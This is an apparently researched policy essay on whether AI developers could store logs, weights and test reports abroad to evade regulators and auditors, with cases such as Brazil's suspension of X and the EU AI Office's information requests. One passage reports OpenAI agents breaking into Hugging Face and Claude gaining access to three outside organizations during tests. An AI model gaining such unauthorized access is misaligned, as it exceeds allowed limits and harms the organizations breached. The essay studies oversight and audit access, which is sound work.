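Article 101 doesn't cover the developer in the test case unless it also provides the general-purpose model underneath its hiring tool. The AI Act's other penalties are weaker for a company of its size. Suppose it has 200 employees and a worldwide turnover of €40 million. The Act caps a small company's fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The cap for giving an authority incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, so the developer would face at most €400,000. The cap for breaching the main duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3%, so it would face at most €1.2 million. The maximum fine for leaving the 0.6 report out of its answer could therefore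 be a third of the maximum for a breach that the report might reveal.

### Adverse inference

A court can also draw an adverse inference, which means deciding the case without the records and assuming that they were unfavourable to the company that withheld them. American judges can treat disputed facts as proven against a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence. If a party has lost electronic records, the judge can draw an adverse inference only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

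In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), foreign insurers denied that an American court had jurisdiction over them, then failed to produce the documents that would have settled the question. The trial judge presumed that he had jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A court in B could likewise presume jurisdiction over a developer that denies doing business there and withholds its sales records.

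European discrimination law fits the test case even better. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average across a relatively large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whom the company had hired, and the company would not say. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a judge could count the refusal towards a presumption of discrimination.

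B's courts could reason similarly. The employers' scores already show that men pass far more often than women, and the developer will not supply the logs that might explain the gap. The employer was the defendant in both European cases, so the employers in B would probably be the first to lose. That would give them a strong reason to demand the logs from the developer or buy another product.

The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a defendant disobeys an order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. But the rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, none of which a rejected applicant has suffered.

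Some laws let regulators draw similar conclusions. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, for example, lets the Commission decide a case on the facts it has if a company doesn't cooperate. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents about its IT systems and the management of its EU business. The Commission thinks this may have obstructed its investigation, which included a surprise inspection in Ireland in December 2025.

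An adverse inference decides who wins but gives B no information about how the model works. This may be enough for the rejected applicants, who want compensation, but it is of little use to an evaluator who needs to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A developer will also prefer the inference whenever the real records are more damaging. If B's court presumes only that the model discriminated, the developer still gains by hiding proof that a manager knew and approved the launch. To remove that gain, the court would have to presume knowledge as well, which a criminal court normally can't do.

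### Managers within reach

French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, on 24 August 2024 after he landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris. Politico reported that investigators had obtained the warrant in March, after Telegram failed to identify a user suspected of child abuse. On 28 August judges placed him under formal investigation. The suspected offences included complicity in crimes that other people committed on Telegram and refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful interception. The judges set bail at €5 million, barred him from leaving France and made him report to the police twice a week. They allowed him to travel to Dubai in March 2025.

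On 23 September 2024, less than a month after his release, Durov announced that Telegram could give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of people who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The previous policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. The sharp rise in disclosures described earlier came after this announcement.

Durov denied that much had changed. He wrote in October that Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018 and had met 2,461 requests from India in the first quarter of 2024, months before his arrest. He attributed the increase in Europe to authorities starting to use the contact point created by EU law. He may be partly right, and police forces probably also sent more requests once they heard that Telegram was answering. But he rewrote the policy within weeks of being charged with refusing to disclose information. The arrest probably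 contributed to the increase, though no public evidence separates its effect from the other causes.

Some laws make managers personally responsible for a company's answers. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who may be prosecuted if the company fails to comply with a demand for information.

The threat works only on people who visit or live in the country. Rich never went back to the United States, and Musk did not attend his interview in Paris. The threat can also lead a company to withdraw the staff a regulator would deal with, as happened in Brazil.

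### Assets and intermediaries within reach

A court that can't reach a company's managers may still be able to freeze its bank accounts or collect money that customers owe it. If the company has neither in the country, as with Clearview and its unpaid fines, the court can turn to other firms.

In the United States, the Treasury or the Attorney General can demand records from any foreign bank that has an account with an American one. If the foreign bank refuses, they can order the American bank to close the account, which would cut the foreign bank off from most dollar payments. Prosecutors used this power in the North Korean sanctions case to reach the Chinese bank that had no American branch. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it.

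AI developers depend on cloud companies for chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal by Heim and others to use these companies as record-keepers and enforcers. The companies know who rents computing power and how much, and they can switch it off. Ansari assesses twenty ways to govern models while people are using them and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs a model itself. Openly released weights are another gap, because users can run them without a large cloud company.

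If the developer rents its servers in C from a cloud company that also does business in B, B's regulator could demand the cloud company's billing and access records, which would show where the files are and who opens them. The cloud company couldn't supply readable logs if the developer had encrypted them, and cutting off the service would stop the tool working for employers.

### Brazil's suspension of X

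Brazil used nearly all of these methods against X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court had ordered X to block accounts as part of investigations into disinformation and threats against the police. X refused, calling the orders censorship. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The site stayed online for its more than 20 million Brazilian users.

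Moraes then had nobody to serve with an order. On 28 August the court posted a summons on X itself, giving the company 24 hours to name a new representative. X did not. Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, reasoning that X and SpaceX were in effect one economic group. Starlink had more than 200,000 customers in Brazil, so it had money there that X lacked.

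On 30 August he suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. Brazil's 2014 internet law applies to foreign companies that serve Brazilians and allows suspension as a penalty. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach the site. He ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that order within hours. A five-justice panel unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September. Starlink said it would not block X until it got its money back, then gave in the next day.

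Later that month Moraes took 18.35 million reais from the frozen accounts, about 11 million of it from Starlink, and then unfroze the accounts. X still had not complied. On 18 September X became available to many Brazilians again after it changed how it routed its traffic. X said this was accidental. Moraes imposed a new fine of 5 million reais a day.

Within a few days X had named a representative and begun blocking the accounts. It then paid the remaining fines, bringing the total to about 28.6 million reais, or a little over $5 million. Moraes let X return on 8 October, 39 days after the suspension.

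Freezing Starlink's accounts got the first fines paid but did not make X obey. X gave in only after almost three weeks offline, during which its rival Bluesky gained more than two million users, mostly from Brazil. The new daily fine and the threat to Starlink's business may also have helped, so it is hard to say how much losing the market contributed. Freezing the accounts was also the most legally questionable step, because Starlink had other shareholders and had not disobeyed the orders against X.

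Moraes wanted X to block accounts, and anyone could check whether it had. It is harder to obtain evidence by suspending a service. In April 2023 a Brazilian judge suspended Telegram because it had not handed over full data on members of neo-Nazi groups. Telegram said it was technically unable to obtain the data because the group in question no longer existed. Three days later an appeals judge lifted the suspension as disproportionate but kept a fine of 1 million reais a day. The developer could likewise tell B's regulator that it cannot hand over logs because it has deleted them.

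### Restricting a general-purpose model

The European Commission has a power like Brazil's over general-purpose models. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that ignores the request can be fined under Article 101. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A recall would achieve little if the provider had openly released the weights.

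The Commission has moved cautiously. It prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers answer questions voluntarily, and to use formal powers if these aren't sufficient. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

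Some of these requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked these developers how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one.

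dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by early October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had gained access to three outside organizations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

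| Power over general-purpose models | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Requests to developers of advanced models and more than 30 companies from 24 August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | None |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | None |
| Interim measures | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | None |

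Both companies replied, and the Commission was still assessing their answers when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

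No provider is known to have refused a request, so the penalties for refusal remain untested. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, the signatories urge the EU to go further, using evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. They note that the strictest duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

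### Orders to delete a model

If a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use, a regulator may order it to delete the model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission did this to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The 2021 order gave the company 90 days to delete the resulting models and algorithms and required a sworn statement that it had done so. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over data its Kurbo app had collected from children. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that privacy regulators in the EU could order a developer to delete a model if lesser measures were not enough.

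The FTC could rely on the sworn statement because the companies were in the United States, where lying under oath is a crime. A regulator has much less assurance if the model is abroad. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator told DeepSeek to destroy the user prompts it had sent to a company in Beijing. Korean officials had no right to search that company's servers, so they could not check for remaining copies themselves.

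Deletion is hard to prove even with full access, because a search can't show that no copy exists elsewhere. The developer in the test case could delete the weights in front of an inspector and keep a copy under a different name. It could also have trained a new model on the old one's outputs, which would preserve much of what the old model had learned from the unlawful data.

B's regulator could instead test the service by saving the model's scores for several hundred invented CVs before the order and submitting the same CVs afterwards. Identical scores would suggest that the developer was still using the old model. Different scores would show that the model behind the service had changed, but not that the developer had deleted the old one. An order to delete a model abroad therefore works mainly as a ban on selling it in B.

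### Securing access before a dispute

B could avoid many of these problems by settling access before the developer makes its first sale.

A **local representative**, which the AI Act already requires, gives the regulator someone to contact. But the representative may hold only formal paperwork. An English judge also ruled in 2021 that people could not sue a representative under privacy law for the foreign company's breaches. Article 54 requires the representative of a general-purpose model's provider to resign and inform the AI Office if it believes the provider is violating its obligations. The resignation warns the regulator but removes its contact just as a dispute begins. B could require the representative to hold a deposit to cover fines.

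Keeping a copy in B would protect the logs best. American securities rules have long required foreign brokers registered in the United States to keep copies of their books there or promise in writing to supply them on demand. Storing the hiring model's logs in B would cost almost nothing. Storing the 915 terabytes of chatbot logs in the earlier example would cost roughly $18,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Such a company could afford that, but the copy would also put an enormous collection of private conversations within reach of thieves and the police in B.

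The developer could instead send B a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs. The regulator could then prove that the developer had tampered with them, but it still couldn't read them without the developer's cooperation.

With **escrow**, the developer deposits the weights with a third party in B, which releases them on agreed conditions, such as a court order. Software buyers already make similar arrangements for source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. An escrow agent would have to check that the deposited weights belong to the model that employers are using, for example by running the same CVs through both. The developer would have to deposit new weights whenever it updated the model.

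The developer could encrypt the deposit and divide the key among itself, the agent and a court in B, so that any two of them could open it. The agent couldn't leak the weights on its own, and the developer couldn't block access.

B could also make **access a condition of sale**. American inspectors have no right to enter a drug factory in India. But since 2012 American law has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker delays or refuses an inspection, so the drug can't lawfully enter the United States. The American law that threatened to delist Chinese companies took the same approach to audits. B could require a developer to accept inspection of its files in C, and forbid employers to use the developer's tool if the developer refused.

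The condition should also cover C's law. Foreign dealers in certain swaps must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission a lawyer's opinion that they can legally give it access to their books. If B demanded a similar opinion, the developer would have to find out about C's blocking statute before selling anything. B could also require the developer to file the results of its pre-launch bias test before launch. The regulator would then have the 0.6 report, or a false filing to prosecute, before the model rejected anyone.

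### Objections

The strongest objection to escrow is the risk of theft, because every additional copy of the weights is another target. An escrow agent that held the weights of several leading models would attract hostile states. Splitting the decryption key reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because somebody must decrypt the weights to test them. For the most capable models, regulators would do better to examine the weights on the developer's own machines, which the Commission's implementing rules allow. American export controls might also prevent a developer from depositing such weights abroad. These objections are weak for a hiring model or copies of its logs.

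Some of these requirements would be expensive for small firms, because a representative, a lawyer's opinion and an inspection cost about the same whether the developer has ten customers or a thousand. B could exempt small developers from escrow and inspections but still require copies of logs, since storage costs less when there are fewer applicants. It shouldn't exempt them from everything, because a small company's model can reject just as many people unfairly.

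Repressive governments can use the same tools. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores after the authorities threatened to prosecute their local employees. If a copy of a chatbot's logs were kept in such a country, the police could read what dissidents had asked. Even Brazil, a democracy, threatened ordinary people with fines for using a VPN.

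Russia already had its own localization law and didn't need a European example, but companies still find it easier to refuse every government than to explain why they obey one and not another. Limiting what the copies contain would help more, because records about job applicants in B that officials can open only with a judge's permission are much less useful to a secret police force than everyone's conversations.

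A regulator's country may also face retaliation. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazil's orders against American social media companies. The US government then imposed sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted in December. That month it also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

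Brazil's Supreme Federal Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 despite the tariff, so retaliation doesn't always work. But a country smaller than Brazil might drop a case over a hiring tool if the case put its exports at risk. It would be safer if several countries adopted the same condition of sale, because A would have to retaliate against all of them. A condition that applied equally to domestic developers would also be harder to portray as an attack on A's companies.

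## How likely developers are to do this

A regulator that can bar a product from its market, or assume the worst about missing records, gives developers a reason not to hide them. That reason may not be strong enough. A developer deciding whether to keep its evidence in another country would compare what it might gain with what it might lose. Moving the evidence pays when

(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × L > r × R + C

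- p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of a penalty for the original breach if the regulator can get the records.
- p<sub>1</sub> is the chance of that penalty if it can't.
- L is the size of the penalty, including any harm it does the developer elsewhere.
- r is the chance that the regulator punishes the developer for refusing to hand the records over.
- R is that punishment, including lost sales.
- C is the running cost of keeping the records out of reach, such as lawyers and slower access for staff (nothing to do with country C).

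Three example developers show how the calculation can come out. The first has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from B. The second, the developer in the test case, earns €2 million a year in B. The third has no sales or assets in B, so it would pay nothing there whatever the regulator decided. The fines are the AI Act maximums worked out earlier, and each refusal costs at most one year's sales. The probabilities, running costs and lawsuits are invented.

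| Developer | Expected gain (€ million) | Expected cost (€ million) | Does moving the records pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, and B would bar its product | 0.3 × 600 = 180 | 0.2 × 4,600 + 5 = 925 | No |
| Large, and B would only fine it | 0.3 × 600 = 180 | 0.2 × 600 + 5 = 125 | Yes |
| Test case, penalty in B only | 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 | 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.05 = 1.25 | No |
| Test case, plus €10 million of lawsuits elsewhere | 0.4 × 11.2 = 4.48 | 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.05 = 1.25 | Yes |
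| No sales in B, penalty in B only | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | No |
| No sales in B, plus €10 million of lawsuits elsewhere | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | Yes |

Whether the large developer would move its records depends on whether B would really bar a product that B's own companies and citizens use. If B would, the developer gains from moving them only when it puts the chance of punishment below about 4%. If B would only fine the developer, that threshold rises to about 29%.

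A developer with no sales in country B can ignore B's fine without moving anything, as Clearview AI has ignored its European fines. It has a reason to move its records only if B could get them through a treaty request to the developer's home country and people there could then use them to sue.

A court raises p<sub>1</sub> when it draws an adverse inference from missing records. If the court always assumed the worst, p<sub>1</sub> would equal p<sub>0</sub> and the developer would gain nothing by hiding its records. For a developer whose bias tests came out well, p<sub>0</sub> is lower than p<sub>1</sub> because the records would clear it, so it would lose by moving them. A regulator therefore has some reason to suspect a developer that hides its records without another explanation.

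The inequality also treats the developer as a single person, but people within the company may have different interests. The manager who approved the launch despite the 0.6 ratio may want the report hidden even if hiding it costs the company more than it saves. An engineer who fears prosecution may refuse to help even if the company would gain.

### The regulator's side of the game

B's regulator can change r, so the developer has to guess what the regulator will do. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. Within one country, it has four steps:

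1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the regulator steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion.
4. Companies that find the rules too costly may leave the market.

The game can end with no regulation, with companies adapting their products to the rules, with some companies complying while others evade, or with companies leaving.

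The likely outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do at the last step. If B's regulator thinks the developer would leave under pressure, and employers in B would miss its product, the regulator may tolerate missing records. A developer that foresees this can move them at little risk. If the regulator expects the developer to stay, it has strong reason to enforce, and the developer does better to comply from the start. Moving the records also interferes with the third step, because a regulator can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about.

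Lancieri and colleagues again see four possible outcomes between countries. Countries may keep separate rules and accept some arbitrage. They may harmonize their rules through treaties, as competition authorities have partly done for mergers. One strict jurisdiction may set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide. Or each country may insist on its own rules whatever the consequences, forcing companies to build separate products or leave some markets.

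They forecast something close to the last outcome, which they call "strategic fragmentation". Countries would insist on independence over matters like computing infrastructure and training data, but cooperate where it suits them. The abstract of the underlying article, Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), describes a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and those of fragmentation, with clubs of like-minded countries as a possible compromise.

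Fragmentation could make hiding records easier or harder. More countries would have laws that block foreign regulators, giving developers more places to choose from, but more countries would also demand local copies, as India did for payment data. The forecast has held up fairly well, though in 2025 its three proponents described the United States as signalling a low-regulation environment that might attract companies. A year later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a developer that had moved there to avoid regulation might not have escaped it.

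The model organizes the possibilities without giving their probabilities. Estimating how many companies would choose evasion requires data on people who faced a similar choice.

### The analogy with offshore finance

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) predicted that AI companies would exploit borders much as the offshore finance industry does. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, runs everything in a leased data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey.

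Both money and AI systems move almost instantly, and officials find them hard to locate or seize abroad. Nussbaum also points to ships, many of which fly the flags of Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. He argues that this should be easier with software, since ships are large and trackable. He concedes that the most effective AI systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, but expects smaller and less constrained organizations to get them as models shrink.

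In April 2009 the G20 countries tried to end bank secrecy by threatening tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third were with other havens and did not help the countries losing tax.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used confidential data on who held deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. It compared, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries signed a treaty, using pairs of countries without a treaty to account for general trends. A treaty cut the deposits it covered by about 11%. Some of those deposits belonged to companies that the treaties didn't affect. If evaders owned about half, they moved roughly 22% of their money and left the rest where it was.

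Most of the money that moved went to other havens. Total deposits in havens remained at about $2.7 trillion, and each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens it had no treaty with. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. The treaties didn't affect deposits between banks, which are unrelated to personal tax, so some other trend probably doesn't explain the result.

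Under these treaties, a tax office got information only on request. It had to name a taxpayer and have grounds for suspicion, which it rarely did. The United States made 894 requests under all its treaties from 2006 to 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Johannesen and Zucman suggest that most evaders may have left their money where it was because the treaties barely changed their chance of being caught, though the data can't confirm this.

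Since 2017, more than 100 countries have begun sending each other bank information automatically under the Common Reporting Standard. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), which covers 1995 to 2018, found that automatic exchange cut foreign-owned deposits in offshore centers by 25% on average, while exchange on request had no significant effect. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates of the reduction range from 12% to 35% across studies.

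Some of the money may still have moved to the United States, the one major financial center that didn't join the Common Reporting Standard. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) estimated that deposits in havens fell by 11.9%, or about $46 billion, relative to other countries after the havens passed the necessary laws. Foreign deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, around the time the standard took effect. The data don't follow individual depositors, so these sums may not be the same money.

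The best evidence on what evaders did comes from Denmark. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched every report from foreign banks to Danish tax and bank transfer records. They estimate that automatic exchange of bank information closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap. Taxpayers brought home 40% of the wealth they would otherwise have hidden, they started declaring another 20%, and auditors could now find a further 10%. The rest stayed hidden, partly because some banks didn't report. When Danes moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, Danish authorities received no report on the account in nearly 30% of cases.

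The Danish study couldn't trace wealth held through shell companies and trusts, so it may overstate the effect on the most sophisticated evaders. Another weakness of bank reporting is that the tax office receiving a report often can't check the foreign bank that wrote it. *When Bankers Become Informants* (2025) examines this problem using leaked records of about 4,500 customers of an Isle of Man bank.

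B's regulator is in a similar position to the French tax office in 2009. It can ask C for specific records about a specific developer, and C may refuse. Going by the tax evidence, if cooperation improved, a minority of developers with something to hide would move their records somewhere less cooperative. Most would do nothing, at least while requests were rare. This suggests that arbitrage may be absent today partly because enforcement is weak, and that more of it could follow once regulators start asking for records regularly.

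### Where the analogy fails

A tax evader relies on the tax office not knowing that an account exists, but B's regulator already knows the developer's name, product and customers. The developer also earns nothing from a hiring model in B unless employers there can use it, whereas money earns a return in any bank. Nussbaum's ships are similarly constrained, because they have to dock somewhere and port authorities can inspect and detain them whatever flag they fly.

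Havens also profit far more from bank deposits than a country could from storing records. At the price of $20 per terabyte a month used earlier, the host of a one-terabyte model would receive $240 a year. No government would write a secrecy law for that income alone, but one might include such a law in a package to attract large data centers, which bring investment and perhaps influence. Saudi Arabia's draft law on AI hubs is a step in that direction.

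Finally, the tax estimates are averages over many thousands of account holders. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their choices could depend on one chief executive or legal department. The averages are a better guide to the many small firms that sell tools like the one in the test case, though these firms, unlike most secret account holders, have customers they could lose.

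### What AI companies have done so far

AI companies have mostly responded to strict rules publicly, and some have talked of leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Lancieri and colleagues note similar talk about Apple and Meta. Departures are rarer, and the example Lancieri and colleagues give, Google's exit from China, was over censorship.

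Developers more commonly delay releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

GovAI's researchers, who had to rely on public sources, tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, many European policymakers suspect that American companies hold products back to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent.

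A company that delays a launch gives up sales to avoid a legal risk. If it thought it could easily launch and keep the evidence from regulators, it would have less reason to wait. So the delays suggest that these four companies take the EU's rules seriously, whichever motive explains them. But nearly all the delays happened before regulators had strong powers over AI models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, and its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed no public releases.

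Companies have also changed their practices on request. In October 2026, *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business) reported that ten developers had changed their data protection practices, or promised to, after pressure from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office. They were Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Stability AI. X and xAI were not among them because the regulator was already investigating them separately.

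DeepSeek is the most surprising name on the list, because it told Italy's regulator in January 2025 that European law didn't apply to it. Within weeks of Italy's order, it revised its privacy policy. LexisNexis' *ICO seeks answers on DeepSeek’s UK data protection* (2025) describes the revision as an apparent effort to meet some of the legal requirements.

The reported changes were easy to make, however. Anthropic explained more clearly in a privacy policy why it uses people's data, and Apple promised to add details to its documents. Neither had to give the regulator anything that might prove a breach. A developer that willingly rewrites a privacy notice might still refuse to produce a damaging test report.

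No documented case has turned up of an AI developer moving weights, logs or decision records to another country to defeat an investigation. The closest case is an allegation about a cloud customer's surveillance data. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's defence ministry was storing vast records of Palestinians' phone calls and messages in Microsoft data centers in Ireland and the Netherlands. In a complaint, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleges that a bulk transfer to Israel began the next day (The Irish Times, *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland*, 2025).

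According to the complaint, which relies on screenshots from whistleblowers, Microsoft kept the data from European regulators by raising the customer's storage quotas, which made the transfer possible, and by opening its own investigation only afterwards. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, and that the transfer was the customer's choice and "in no way impeded" its investigation. That investigation led Microsoft to stop providing some services in September. Ireland's Data Protection Commission was still assessing the complaint when the newspaper reported it in December 2025.

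If the allegation is true, the customer moved its files within a day of the exposure, and the cloud company could have slowed the transfer. This wouldn't be a case of a developer hiding its own conduct, because the customer was a government and nobody has proved why it moved the data.

The lack of a known case involving a developer is weak evidence that none has happened. A company that succeeded would leave little for outsiders to find, and the public learned the full extent of Uber's kill switch only from a leak years later. Developers have also had few investigations to defeat, because regulators have only begun to use their powers under the AI Act.

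### Likelihood by type of developer

**Frontier laboratories** are unlikely to move records to defeat a regulator. They have large sales to lose and many employees who could report it, and several are trying to persuade governments that they can be trusted. Those based in the United States already keep much of their evidence there, so a European regulator has to ask for it across a border anyway. Laboratories that resist a request are more likely to argue that it is too broad or that American export controls forbid them to comply. A laboratory choosing between two equally good places to store old test reports might still let its lawyers pick the one that regulators find harder to reach, and outsiders would struggle to detect this milder form of arbitrage.

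This judgment assumes the Commission is willing to act. If a laboratory refused a request and received at most a modest fine, other laboratories would notice, and the large developer's calculation in the table would move from the first row towards the second.

**Smaller commercial firms** have the strongest incentive. A firm like the one in the test case can face a penalty worth avoiding but sell too little in B to lose much by refusing. Its incentive is stronger if the same report would hurt it in other countries. It also gets less attention from journalists and has fewer employees who might talk. But many such firms have no lawyer who thinks about data location, and they store files wherever their cloud provider suggests. A firm that wanted to get rid of evidence would probably find it easier to let logs expire, or never write the report, than to set up a company abroad.

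There is very little evidence about small firms. The GovAI data cover only four very large companies. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a trade group's survey in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American ones. The trade group has an interest in showing that regulation hurts, and a delay isn't evidence that anyone hid anything. A reasonable guess is that a small minority of these firms will move records once hiring rules apply, and that most of those that do will go undetected unless an employee or customer complains.

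**Firms with no local sales** can usually ignore a foreign regulator, so they have little need for arbitrage against it. They are more likely to use arbitrage against their own government or people suing them at home. This group would also include the operators Nussbaum worries about, who run a small model from wherever the law is weakest. These operators might well spread their companies and servers across borders, but mainly to avoid arrest or a shutdown of their service. Records would matter less to them because they would probably keep very few.

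**Developers backed by a hostile state** are very likely to withhold evidence and very unlikely to need to move it. Their home government can refuse requests on their behalf or, like China's, bar them from answering without its approval. These developers may still cooperate on matters that don't require disclosure, as DeepSeek has done in Italy and Britain, because they want users there. Their government may not want to lose those users either, which gives B some influence. The government could also offer to protect foreign developers that store their records on its territory, but few companies would trust its officials with valuable weights just to avoid a fine.

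## Whether it undermines audit-based AI governance

Audit-based governance relies on outside examiners who check a developer's claims against the developer's own evidence. If a developer can keep that evidence in country C, where no auditor can see it, the system might fail for the developers that most need auditing. The argument has four premises:

1. Auditors need evidence that only the developer has.
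2. The developer can put this evidence where no regulator can compel it.
3. Developers would do so when the evidence is damaging.
4. Regulators have no adequate substitute for it.

All four claims are partly true. The claim that regulators have no substitute is the weakest, because a regulator that can't see the evidence can still keep the product off its market.

### What auditors learn from outputs, weights and documents

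How much access an auditor needs from the developer depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

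| Access | What an auditor of the hiring model can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the model scores CVs that differ only in the applicant's name | Whether it fails on inputs nobody tried, and whether customers get the same model |
| Weights | Which changes to a CV move the score most, and whether brief retraining brings out behaviour the developer had suppressed | What the developer knew before the launch |
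| Internal documents | Which tests the developer ran, what they showed and who approved the release | Whether the documents are complete |

Testing a CV-screening model can show that it marks down women's names, but testing 10,000 CVs without finding a fault doesn't rule one out. Access to the weights reduces this problem because the auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to reveal a fault instead of guessing.

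Outside tests can sometimes make up for poor internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't do such research.

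That worked because the model fell short of the dangerous ability. Later in 2026, METR took up the question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The same approach would not have worked there, because nobody can measure that speedup by querying a released model.

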